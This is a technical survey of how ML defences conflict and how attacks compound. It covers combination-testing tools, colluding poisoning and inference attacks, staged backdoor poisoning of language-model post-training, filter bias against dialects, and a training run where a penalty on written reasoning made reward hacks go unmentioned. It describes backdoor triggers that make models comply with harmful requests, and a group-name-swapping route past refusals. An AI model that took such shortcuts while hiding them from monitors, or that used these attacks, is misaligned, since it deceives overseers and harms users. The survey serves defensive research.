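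Adversarial training does not rely on a weakness, so Def\Con predicts that pruning the model afterwards will cause no problem. However, Duddu and colleagues suggest that pruning removes both the parameters that memorise poisoned images and those that help the model resist attack, because the two sets overlap.

The results on faces look more like overwriting. The combined model had no robustness, and its ordinary accuracy was 80.3%, the same as the undefended model's, as if it had never been adversarially trained. Def\Con does not check for overwriting in this case, because it does so only when both defences act at the same stage, and pruning acts after training.

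Asking that question across stages as well would catch the pruning conflict but wrongly reject four compatible pairs, such as fairness training followed by pruning. The number of correct answers would fall from 27 to 24. A better rule would have to take into account which parameters each defence needs, and a developer can find that out only by examining the model.

The fingerprint probably fails after fairness training because it relies on the decision boundary, which fairness training moves. None of the 36 combinations of settings tried on the face data helped.

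Tuning resolved the conflict between the two watermarks, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy from 81% to 86%. The evidence is thin, because only one of 18 settings worked, and it marked 30% of the training images and changed ten times as many answers as before. The resulting watermark accuracy of 70.2% counts as a success because accuracy had varied by about nine points between runs when the watermark was used alone.

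### Running the combinations

Instead of predicting which defences can be combined, researchers can run many combinations automatically. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for image models. The study began with 35 published defences, but most of them did not reach the experiments.

| Step | Defences left |
|---|---|
| Surveyed | 35 |
| Code publicly available | 24 |
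| Designed for images | 20 |
| Ran with consistent results | 14 |
| Built into Landseer | 11 |

All four defences designed for tables were fairness methods. Other defences failed because of bugs, missing files or outdated software. Two well-known versions of adversarial training ran correctly, but their software was incompatible with the other defences. Even working code could need changes. For example, one outlier detector only listed suspicious records, so the team had to add a step that deleted them before the next defence could run.

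About 40% of the defences could therefore be made to run, which Sharma and colleagues compare with about 20% in an earlier study of security papers. A developer choosing defences from the literature should expect to rule out many because they cannot be made to run, before checking whether the rest conflict.

Landseer packages each defence with the software it needs, then runs every valid sequence of defences and reuses the results of steps that several sequences share. Its 11 defences gave more than 700 combinations, all tested on CIFAR-10 with one small network. To find the cause of a change, Landseer compares each combination with the same one minus a single defence, then looks for the smallest combination in which the change appears.

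Sharma and colleagues compared 15 pairs with earlier results. Twelve agreed, including conflicts between backdoor watermarks and adversarial training, and between adversarial training and later pruning. The other three contradicted earlier work, because Landseer found conflicts where previous papers had reported or predicted none:

- adversarial training and fingerprints
- DP-SGD and fingerprints
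- adversarial training and explanations

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in what they measured and in how large a loss they called a conflict.

| | Szyller and Asokan | Duddu and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, faces | CIFAR-10 |
| Privacy budget | ε = 3 | ε = 1.36 and 2.89 | ε = 50 |
| Measure of privacy | ε | ε | ε and success of membership inference |
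| A fingerprint works if | p is at most 0.001 | p is below 0.05 | Its confidence score holds up |
| Conflict if | Accuracy or robustness falls by over 10 points, or a watermark by over 30 | Any measure is worse than for the defence alone | Any measure worsens by over 2% |

The choice of threshold alone can change whether two defences count as conflicting. DP-SGD cut the radioactive-data score on the digits by two thirds, but Szyller and Asokan saw no conflict because the owner could still detect the mark. With a 2% threshold, DP-SGD and radioactive data would also conflict, bringing the total to four of the six pairs.

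A 2% threshold is also very low. When Sharma and colleagues checked whether published defences still worked, they allowed a 3% difference because results typically vary that much between runs. Noise of that size could make many compatible pairs look like conflicts, especially when passing the threshold on any one of several measures counts as a conflict. If noise alone pushed each of five independent measures past the threshold one time in five, about two thirds of compatible pairs would appear to conflict.

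The two disagreements over fingerprints probably arise because the studies used different thresholds and measures. This kind of fingerprint is taken from the finished model without changing it, so it cannot make the model less robust or less private, and any real loss must be in the fingerprint's performance. The fingerprint could lose several per cent of its confidence and still identify a copy with near certainty, which would count as a success in the two earlier studies.

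Sharma and colleagues offer other explanations, noting that Duddu and colleagues only predicted the result for adversarial training and fingerprints, and that Szyller and Asokan used a different version of adversarial training. Lukas and colleagues also found a conflict, but they used a fingerprint made from adversarial examples, which adversarial training is designed to resist.

The privacy budget probably doesn't explain the disagreement over DP-SGD. Weak privacy should interfere with a fingerprint less than strong privacy does, yet the only study that found a conflict, Landseer, used the weakest privacy. Its budget of ε = 50 guarantees almost no privacy, so a bank can learn little from its DP-SGD results about combinations with strong privacy.

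The disagreement over explanations may be real, although Sharma and colleagues used a different explanation method and different images, which could account for it. Even in Duddu and colleagues' own results, adversarial training raised the explanation error on the clothing images from 0.12 to 0.22, well beyond the variation between runs, though it lowered the error on the faces from 0.59 to 0.15. Duddu and colleagues had said that a loss on either dataset would count as a conflict, yet they counted this pair as compatible. If it is a conflict, Def\Con was right about 26 of the 30 new pairs before tuning.

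### Stage and order

Landseer also found that a conflict can depend on when a defence acts. Adversarial training and a backdoor watermark each conflicted with pruning after training, but neither conflicted with filtering outliers before training. Replacing adversarial training with a separate network that cleans suspicious inputs left the fingerprint intact.

A developer should not choose the filter and the input cleaner for this reason alone. Duddu and colleagues tested neither, because attackers can get around both. A weak defence may be easy to combine with others because it does little. Landseer also judged the filter by how well it detected outliers, which does not show whether it would stop a determined attacker.

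Order can matter within a stage too. Filtering outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than the reverse when the model also had adversarial training or pruning. Sharma and colleagues found that the order did not matter without a third defence. A filter that runs after marking likely deletes some marked images because they look unusual. In these experiments, the owner marked 10% of the images and the filter expected 10% of the data to be outliers, so it could have removed many marks. However, this does not explain why the order mattered only with a third defence.

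### Three or more defences

Def\Con checks a larger combination pair by pair. If two defences act at the same stage, the developer looks for an order in which they do not conflict, then checks them against the defences at later stages. Def\Con rejects the whole combination if any pair conflicts and otherwise accepts it.

Duddu and colleagues tested this on combinations of three defences. Aalto SSG describes these as the first successful examples in the literature. The text mentions five combinations, but the results cover six.

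| Defences, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, explanation, watermark on answers | Robustness and watermark held up, but explanation error on clothing was 0.96, compared with 0.12 alone |
| Fine-tuning against poisons, explanation, watermark on answers | No clear loss |
| Pruning, explanation, watermark on answers | No clear loss on faces; the clothing figures are identical to those in the row above |
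| Data watermark, fairness training, explanation | No clear loss on faces, but a fairness gap of exactly zero |
| Data watermark, fairness training, watermark on answers | No clear loss on faces, but a fairness gap of exactly zero |
| Fairness training, pruning, explanation | No clear loss on faces |

The identical figures are probably a copying error, since pruning alone left a 66% attack success rate on the clothing images, while the table gives 9.8%. The fairness gaps of zero raise the same doubt as before. The last combination is the most convincing, because two of its defences change the model and both still worked. None of the six combinations includes differential privacy or pairs two defences that act during training. Duddu and colleagues present them only as examples of what is possible.

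The combination in the first row gives reason to doubt that checking defences in pairs is enough. The explanation error on the clothing images was 0.22 with adversarial training and 0.11 with the watermark on answers, but 0.96 with both. If the 0.96 is correct, no pairwise test would have revealed the problem. It may be a measurement error, because a watermark on answers does not change the model being explained, and the same combination caused no such problem on the face images.

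The results for Landseer's larger combinations are similarly open to question. Sharma and colleagues recorded a sharp fall in robustness with one combination of five defences, but a sharp improvement when they added a fingerprint or an explanation. Neither addition changes the model, so neither should affect its robustness. The reversal may come from variation between runs or a different baseline, but the published results give only the direction and rough size of each change. The same caution applies to the finding that defences acting before or during training interfere with others in more than 95% of combinations, especially since improvements also count as interference.

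Even if these results turn out to be noise, testing defences in pairs can miss losses that add up. Suppose a bank uses adversarial training and will accept a loss of up to five points in accuracy under attack when it adds other defences. A watermark lowers this accuracy by four points, and so does fairness training. Each passes when paired with adversarial training, but if the losses add up, using all three lowers it by eight points, which exceeds the bank's limit.

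Testing every combination is not practical either. Eleven defences make 55 pairs, 165 groups of three and 330 groups of four, before counting different orders and settings. But a bank only needs to test the groups it might use. If it has chosen four defences, it can first check the six pairs with Def\Con's questions. This takes little time and should catch an obvious mistake, such as planting a backdoor watermark and then removing backdoors.

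The bank can then train one version of the model with all four defences and four versions that each leave out one, and run every test on all five. If accuracy under attack recovers only when the bank leaves out the watermark, the watermark is involved in the problem. Training each version five times produces 25 models, which is feasible for a credit model that trains in minutes. The bank should decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept on each measure, and set that limit above the variation between runs.

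## What happens when attackers cooperate?

Researchers usually test a defence against one attack at a time. A model can pass every such test and still be exposed, because one attack can make another easier.

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) let an attacker add a few misleading records to the training data and later run membership inference on the finished model. On CIFAR-10, adding eight records per target image raised the share of training images the attack identified from 7% to 59%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

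The added records make the model depend more on the target's own record. Suppose a credit model decides by a vote among the most similar past loans, and the attacker's records leave that vote tied. If the borrower's real record is in the data, it breaks the tie, so the model's answer reveals whether the bank used it. The effect is similar but less clear-cut in neural networks. For one picture of a ship, the model was at least 99.98% confident of the right label whether or not it had trained on the picture, so an attacker could learn nothing. After poisoning, its confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% if it had trained on the picture and never exceeded 2.4% if it had not.

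The records that had seemed safest lost the most protection. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, the attack's success rate rose from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. Among the easiest 5%, it was already 73% and hardly changed. A bank that runs membership inference only on a clean model could therefore wrongly conclude that its typical borrowers are at little risk.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a defence that limits each record's loss, much as DP-SGD limits gradients, but without noise. A very strict limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, while test accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Poisoning then tripled the attack's success at low false alarm rates. The success rate was still low, but testing the privacy attack without poisoning would have missed the increase. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any dataset,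 including a poisoned one.

### A guideline for predicting cooperation

The 2026 survey by Duddu and colleagues is the first attempt at a general framework. It defines collusion as explicit coordination in which attackers use the outcome of one attack to improve another, and covers two kinds of collusion.

In the first kind, an attacker tampers with (poisons) the training data so that later attacks on the finished model work better. Poisoning can lengthen the tail of the data distribution, or make the model treat training records or particular groups more distinctively. All three effects are among the memorisation factors described earlier.

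In the second kind of cooperation, both attackers target the finished model, and one learns something that the other needs. For example, an applicant trying to turn a refusal into an approval may send the model hundreds of queries and discard most of the answers. A competitor of the model's owner who wants to copy the model could buy those answers or share the cost of the queries.

| Successful attack | What it gives the next attacker |
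|---|---|
| Evasion | Altered inputs, which are useful as practice data |
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model, and sometimes its design |
| Membership inference | Records known to be in the training data |
| Data reconstruction | Approximate training records |
| Attribute or distribution inference | The make-up of the training data |

The guideline predicts whether two attackers would gain from cooperating by comparing what the first attack changes with what the second depends on. They should gain if the first attack increases a factor that helps the second, but not if it increases one that hinders it. If the attacks share no factor, the guideline cannot be used to make a prediction.

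The prediction must also account for what the second attacker already has. Someone who can see the model's parameters does not need a stolen copy, and someone who knows only its design needs a copy less than someone who knows nothing about the model. An attacker who holds all the training data gains nothing from another attacker's membership inference. Cooperation therefore matters most when a capable first attacker helps a second who would seem weak alone.

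The guideline's main weakness is that it almost always predicts cooperation. It does so for all 30 pairs of attacks on a finished model and for six of the seven pairs that begin with poisoning. One of these predictions is that attribute inference helps distribution inference by revealing the make-up of the data. This doesn't follow from the survey's own tables, which don't list this make-up as something distribution inference needs.

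### The five tests

Earlier studies had covered 18 of these 37 pairs. Duddu and colleagues tested five of the other 19. The table shows the best result with help, except in the first two rows, where 5% of the data was poisoned.

| First attack, second attack | Data | Measure of the second attack | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, extraction | CIFAR-10 | Copy's fidelity | 89.6% | 84.4% |
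| Poisoning, extraction | CIFAR-100 | Copy's fidelity | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Extraction, distribution inference | CelebA | Accuracy, 45% or 55% of one sex | 70% | 99% |
| Extraction, distribution inference | UTKFace | Accuracy, 45% or 55% of one race | 55% | 93% |
| Reconstruction, membership inference | CIFAR-10 | Training images identified | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Reconstruction, membership inference | CIFAR-100 | Training images identified | 2.5% | 2.8% |
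| Reconstruction, attribute inference | CelebA | AUC | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| Reconstruction, attribute inference | UTKFace | AUC | 62.9% | 67.4% |
| Reconstruction, distribution inference | CelebA | Accuracy, 50% or 90% of one sex | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Reconstruction, distribution inference | UTKFace | Accuracy, 50% or 90% of one sex | 60.3% | 75.3% |

All five predictions were correct, and Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) concludes that the guideline "accurately predicts" new cases. But always predicting cooperation would have been correct in four of the five cases.

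The first test is the most informative because it is the only one in which the guideline predicted no benefit. The attacker trained a copy on up to 25,000 of the target's answers. Poisoning did lower the copy's fidelity, but it also lowered the target's accuracy, from 87% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 34% on CIFAR-100. The copies were about as accurate as the damaged targets, which may simply have been harder to imitate because they were unreliable. It is also unclear how much data was poisoned, since the survey's text gives rates of 0.05% to 0.2% and its results table gives 5% to 20%.

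Extraction helped distribution inference the most. An attacker trying to guess the make-up of the training data normally trains shadow models independently, but here the attacker trained them on the target's own answers, which needed only ordinary query access. The attack worked almost as well when the copies had a different design from the target. Without extraction, the results varied by up to 18 points between runs, but the gains from extraction were larger. Every copy of one target should reflect that target's training-data ratio, and Duddu and colleagues do not explain how the attacker obtained examples of both ratios.

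The other three tests required much more access. The first attacker could see inside the model, as a participant in shared training might, and reconstructed some of its training records. The second attacker used those records to replace a quarter, half or three quarters of their own practice data. This improved distribution inference by 11 to 24 points. Membership inference identified at most 20 more images per 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and three more on CIFAR-100, and the gains shrank when the attacker replaced three quarters of the data. Duddu and colleagues suspect this is because errors in the reconstructed images add up. Reconstructing people's photographs is already a worse breach than either of the attacks it assists.

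### Poisoning a language model in stages

Developers often fine-tune a language model on example replies and then train it on human preferences between pairs of replies. A different supplier may provide the data for each stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when attackers poison more than one stage in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their backdoor was an innocent-looking phrase that made the model comply with harmful requests.

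Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse (2%) made the backdoor trigger work more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate almost to zero. A developer would reasonably think the backdoor was gone, but poisoned preference data could bring it back.

The size of the effect depended on the preference training method. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs. The table shows how often the trigger worked on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

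| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |

Splitting the poison between the stages made the attack only slightly more effective, because poisoned preference pairs were already effective alone. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so equal total percentages do not mean equal numbers of poisoned records.

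The interaction was stronger with the other method, which trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then trains the language model to score well with it. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Together they made the trigger work on the larger models, but not on the smallest one. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for cases like this, where each attack looks negligible until someone tests both together.

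But these results come from one attacker who used the same trigger at both stages. When the team simulated separate attackers with different triggers on a model with 8 billion parameters, the attacks did not visibly reinforce each other. With DPO, the later attacker's trigger dominated when a prompt contained both. With a reward model, the earlier trigger had no measurable effect and the later one had very little. The experiments show that poisoning several stages is dangerous if someone coordinates it, but not that unconnected attackers pose a larger threat together.

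The success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also tested DPO and found that poisoning 10% of preference pairs produced a backdoor that worked only 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Poisoning 2% was enough for complete success on Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model.

### Attackers who get in each other's way

Attackers with conflicting aims can weaken one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied chatbots that look up documents before answering. Several attackers planted documents, each promoting a different false answer to the same question. The strongest method's success rate fell from 87% when used alone to 58% when attackers competed, and the second strongest fell from 84% to 12%. These rates count each attacker separately,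 so the drop does not show that the chatbot gave fewer false answers, since one attacker may fail only because the chatbot gave a competitor's false answer.

Backdoors can also compete with each other. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that when organisations train a model together, attackers with different targets tend to compete for the same parameters, so only the dominant one succeeds. Defenders cannot rely on this conflict, because the researchers also designed a method that avoids it. *Coward* (2025) reports that backdoors aimed at the same answer tend to coexist, while those aimed at different answers interfere.

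One attacker can also plant several backdoors in case a defense removes some of them. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), defensive fine-tuning removed about 56% of backdoors planted alone but only 36% of those planted together.

### Two attackers or one?

There is little evidence that separate attackers cooperate against machine learning models. Duddu and colleagues argue that attackers have good reason to cooperate, but the real-world examples they give come from cryptocurrency fraud and markets for stolen data.

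A single attacker who both adds the poisoned records and queries the model seems more likely than two who cooperate. The poisoning attack in *Truth Serum* works only if both steps have the same target, so two strangers would have to agree on the target and trust each other. The bank's data broker, for example, could do both by supplying records of old loans and later sending applications through a price-comparison site.

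When several parties train a model together, each can both poison the training data and try to extract private information from the model. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with an honest party and a malicious one, each supplying half of the data. Poisoning reduced the attacker's false alarm rate from 24% to 3% when identifying half of the honest party's records. Cryptography that hides each party's records during training would not prevent this attack, because the attacker follows the protocol while supplying harmful data.

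Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, call it "overly strong" to assume that one attacker can act both during and after training. Their objection is fair when the attacker is a customer who can only send queries, and it also fits some language models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that anyone who posts on the web may reach the pre-training data, but that ordinary web users cannot reach the later stages. Poisoning several of those later stages would probably take an insider or a major supplier.

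Even a customer can combine attacks. Liu and colleagues measured how much each image had to be altered before the model's answer changed, and used this to improve membership inference. On one CIFAR-10 model, the attack's accuracy rose from 66% to 85%. On a model trained with differential privacy, it rose from 53% to 66%, so the original attack had made the model look more private than it was. The higher accuracy is consistent with the privacy guarantee, because the budgets tested (ε = 10 to 50) are too large to rule out such an attack.

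Attackers can cooperate without an agreement. If a thief publishes a copy of the bank's model, anyone can study the copy without querying the bank.

### What this changes in threat modelling

Landseer, the program that tests combinations of defences, instead relies on Sharma and colleagues' assumption that combining threats creates no new class of attack that the matching defences can't handle together.

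Some defences may still work when attackers cooperate. Differential privacy with a small ε limits membership inference however the attacker has poisoned the data, and a good filter might remove the poison first. But testing each defence only against its own attack cannot show whether it works against cooperating attackers. A model with strict loss limits would pass an ordinary membership inference test, and a language model with a dormant backdoor would pass a test for its trigger. Assuming that defences still work is a reasonable way to keep a large set of experiments manageable, but a developer should not treat that assumption as a finding.

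A threat model that lists one attacker per risk has the same problem. The bank could instead list what each outside party can add to the data, what it can query and what it can see, then look for parties with more than one kind of access. The number of combinations stays manageable because most applicants can only send queries and most suppliers can only add data. The bank should also consider what a party could do with a stolen copy of the model or a leaked set of records.

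To test the risk from the data broker, the bank could train a test version of the model with a few misleading records aimed at known borrowers, including typical ones, and repeat its membership inference test on it. It should also check incoming data for nearly identical loans with opposite outcomes. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to hide their added records, so a simple check might catch an attack like theirs, but a more careful attacker could try to avoid it.

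## Do language models and image generators show the same interactions?

Language models and image generators show some of the same interactions as classifiers, but they also add new ones because their output can itself do harm. Suppose the bank runs a customer-service chatbot fine-tuned on 100,000 past conversations. The worst privacy leak from the credit model is usually a hint that someone's record was in the training data, whereas the chatbot could print that person's account number. It could also insult a customer or explain how to launder money.

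Duddu and colleagues point out that generators can overfit very little and still repeat memorised records word for word, especially if the model is large or the training data contain duplicates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability of writing a whole passage is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the model will write that exact passage about once in a million billion attempts. If each has a probability of 0.99, it will do so about 60% of the time. A few hundred passages like this barely change an average over billions of words. The gap between training and test performance, a useful warning sign for the credit model, can therefore stay near zero while the chatbot leaks.

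The defences differ too. Developers filter text before training, train the model on human preferences, and screen prompts and replies. They can also try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model (unlearning) or alter its internal signals while it runs (steering).

### Preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five properties of four language models before and after preference training. The models had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned them on the preferred replies from about 100,000 comparisons, then applied either DPO or a reward model. With a reward model, the main part of what training maximises is

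$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the fine-tuned model it started from. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_0$. The formula has no term for bias or privacy, so training reduces bias or improves privacy only if the people who compared the replies happened to prefer less biased or more private ones.

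| Property | Test | Change | Step with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Does the model agree with 1,152 stereotyped statements? | From under 40% to over 80% | Fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Does it recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong? | Missed 57% before, 38% to 40% after | Both helped |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Does it reveal details that a user asked it to keep secret? | Leaks rose by 12% | Preference step |
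| Toxicity | How harmful are its continuations of about 1,200 provocative openings? | No clear change | The steps roughly cancelled out |

The reported 150% average increase in bias must be a relative change, and the figures for truthfulness and privacy appear to be relative changes too. Toxicity changed little because even the preferred replies included some toxic ones. An automatic scorer rated 5.7% of the preferred replies highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected replies. Fine-tuning taught the models some of this toxicity, and the preference step then reduced it.

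The wording of the test questions may explain part of the pattern. "Yes" is the biased answer in the bias test, and it is always the correct answer in the ethics test, which asks whether an action is immoral and includes only immoral actions. A model that said yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that preference training makes models more likely to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the rise in bias, not the gain in ethics. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of that gain is real.

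The privacy result also concerns a different risk from membership inference. The secret was in the conversation, not in the training data, so differentially private training would not have protected it. A bank that lets its chatbot see a customer's file needs a separate control over what the chatbot may repeat and to whom.

Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but they tested only small ones with general-purpose preference data. Some developers already add safety labels or separate reward models for particular rules. The effects are therefore probably different in size in current chatbots, but it is still necessary to measure all five properties.

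Preference training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier tests in which language models wrote positively about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. Reward models may contribute to this gap, since they were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language. A bank that tests its chatbot only with prompts that name groups could miss this bias.

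### Filters that block some speakers more than others

Training data causes a similar problem in filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. In a later study, annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so some of the prejudice probably came from the people who labelled the data.

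Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the filters that screen prompts for image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite each one in five dialects.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts blocked by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
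|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, blocks anything with a toxicity score above 0.5. It gave a description of an unmade bed with an open laptop a score of 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

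Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting only to unusual spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a text-comparison program showed that they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos hardly changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T blocked, so features of the dialects themselves seem responsible.

LatentGuard blocked harmful prompts more often when they were written in dialect. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but a filter is meant to block harmful prompts, so the higher rates mean better protection. LatentGuard also blocked more harmless prompts in African American English (8.1%, compared with 3.8% in standard English), although typos alone caused most of an equally large rise.

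The remedy seems to need little data. A filter trained only on standard English had an average gap of 11.5 points in false alarm rates between dialects and standard English. Writing 1% of the training prompts in dialect, about 40 out of 4,150, cut the gap to 0.1 points. The remedy will probably work less well for real users. One program wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. The harmful prompts also came from a different source than the harmless ones, which may have made them easy to tell apart.

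Errors on reclaimed slurs are harder to fix because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None reliably matched the communities' labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Some of the moderation systems only mark posts as safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory", which may exaggerate those systems' errors.

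*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) offers some counter-evidence. It put the names of seven groups into 421 identical sentence patterns and tested four language models as hate-speech filters. Most of the differences in false alarms disappeared, because they had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which the original test set included for only some groups. This suggests that newer filters handle simple mentions of a group better, though not perfectly. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two language models flagged a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Swapping group names also does not test the effect of dialect, so the two sets of results are compatible.

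Filters can also protect some groups less than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse to write toxic text about some groups but comply for others, typically more dominant ones. An attacker can therefore target a protected group indirectly, for example by asking for an insult about a group the model doesn't protect and then changing the group's name.

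Developers cannot rely on a safety filter to correct the bias that preference training may add. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that safety filters were accurate on hateful text but poor at detecting stereotypes. A chatbot reply that politely agrees with a stereotype could therefore pass the filter.

Developers also filter the text a model learns from, and the choice of filter matters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four such filters with three that screen a finished model's text, and found that several were only weakly correlated with each other. It also cites a 2021 finding that word blocklists remove harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. Filtering training text can leave a model with less to learn about a group, and later filters cannot restore what was removed.

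### Steering, concept removal and unlearning

Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of making an image generator itself safer. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to the generator's internal version of the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image away from harmful concepts at each step of generation.

| Measure | PromptGuard | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images that changed substantially, standard English | 20% | 1% |
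| Harmless images that changed substantially, dialects | 40% to 50% | Under 1% |
| Harmful images still harmful, dialects, first detector | 1% to 9% | 78% to 88% |
| Harmful images still harmful, dialects, second detector | 5% to 15% | 54% to 66% |

Steering treated dialects much more equally, but it left most of the harmful images harmful. Its side effects may be small partly because it did so little, a problem that also affected some of the weaker defences in the tests of combinations. A fair comparison would require strengthening the steering until it stopped as many harmful images as PromptGuard, then measuring the side effects again.

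Steering a language model works by adding a vector $v$ to its internal signals $h$, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

Suppose $v$ makes the model refuse more often, and its tendency towards another behaviour depends on the score $u\cdot h$. Steering changes that score by $\alpha\,u\cdot v$, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. If the model represents dialect and rudeness in overlapping ways, steering it away from rudeness could also make it treat dialect speakers differently. This prediction relies on the simplifying assumption that behaviour depends on a single linear score, but a developer can use it to decide what to measure before increasing $\alpha$.

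Concept erasure changes an image generator's parameters so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as nudity. Kim and colleagues mention these methods but did not test them, so their steering results may not apply. Erasure makes a lasting change to parameters that other concepts may share, so a developer who removes nudity should check, for instance, whether the generator can still produce medical illustrations.

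Unlearning aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the deleted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient methods based on local updates cannot achieve this in general, because their result depends on the model's training history. Suppose the bank trained one chatbot on customer conversations and then on safe behaviour, and another in the reverse order. If a customer asked the bank to delete a conversation, the same unlearning procedure could give different results for the two chatbots. A test showing that one still refuses dangerous requests would not establish that the other does too.

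Even perfect unlearning could reduce other people's privacy. It would produce the same model as deleting the records and retraining, and in the outlier experiments described earlier, doing that made other records easier to identify.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to spot problems such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model scores well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work. Training a model not to take such shortcuts can make its written reasoning less informative.

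Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

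Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total rose by 26%. By the end there would be 126 hacks, 46 silent and 80 acknowledged. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by about a tenth. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features of hacking, not a count of hacks. Still, a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

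In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. It is one small experiment, but the mechanism is plausible because leaving out a word is easier than solving a hard task honestly.

The experiments with classifiers could not have revealed this conflict between safety and transparency, because feature scores are computed from a finished model, while training shapes a chatbot's written reasoning directly. The bank should therefore keep some checks on behaviour that don't depend on the reasoning, such as running the chatbot's code on tests it was never given.

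### Differential privacy for language models

Developers can now train a language model with differential privacy from the start, but one such model, VaultGemma, was less useful than ordinary ones. Fine-tuning an existing model privately reduces its usefulness less. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to label 67,349 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. Without privacy, it was 95.8% accurate. With DP-SGD, accuracy was about 94% at ε = 8 and 88% to 90% at ε = 1.

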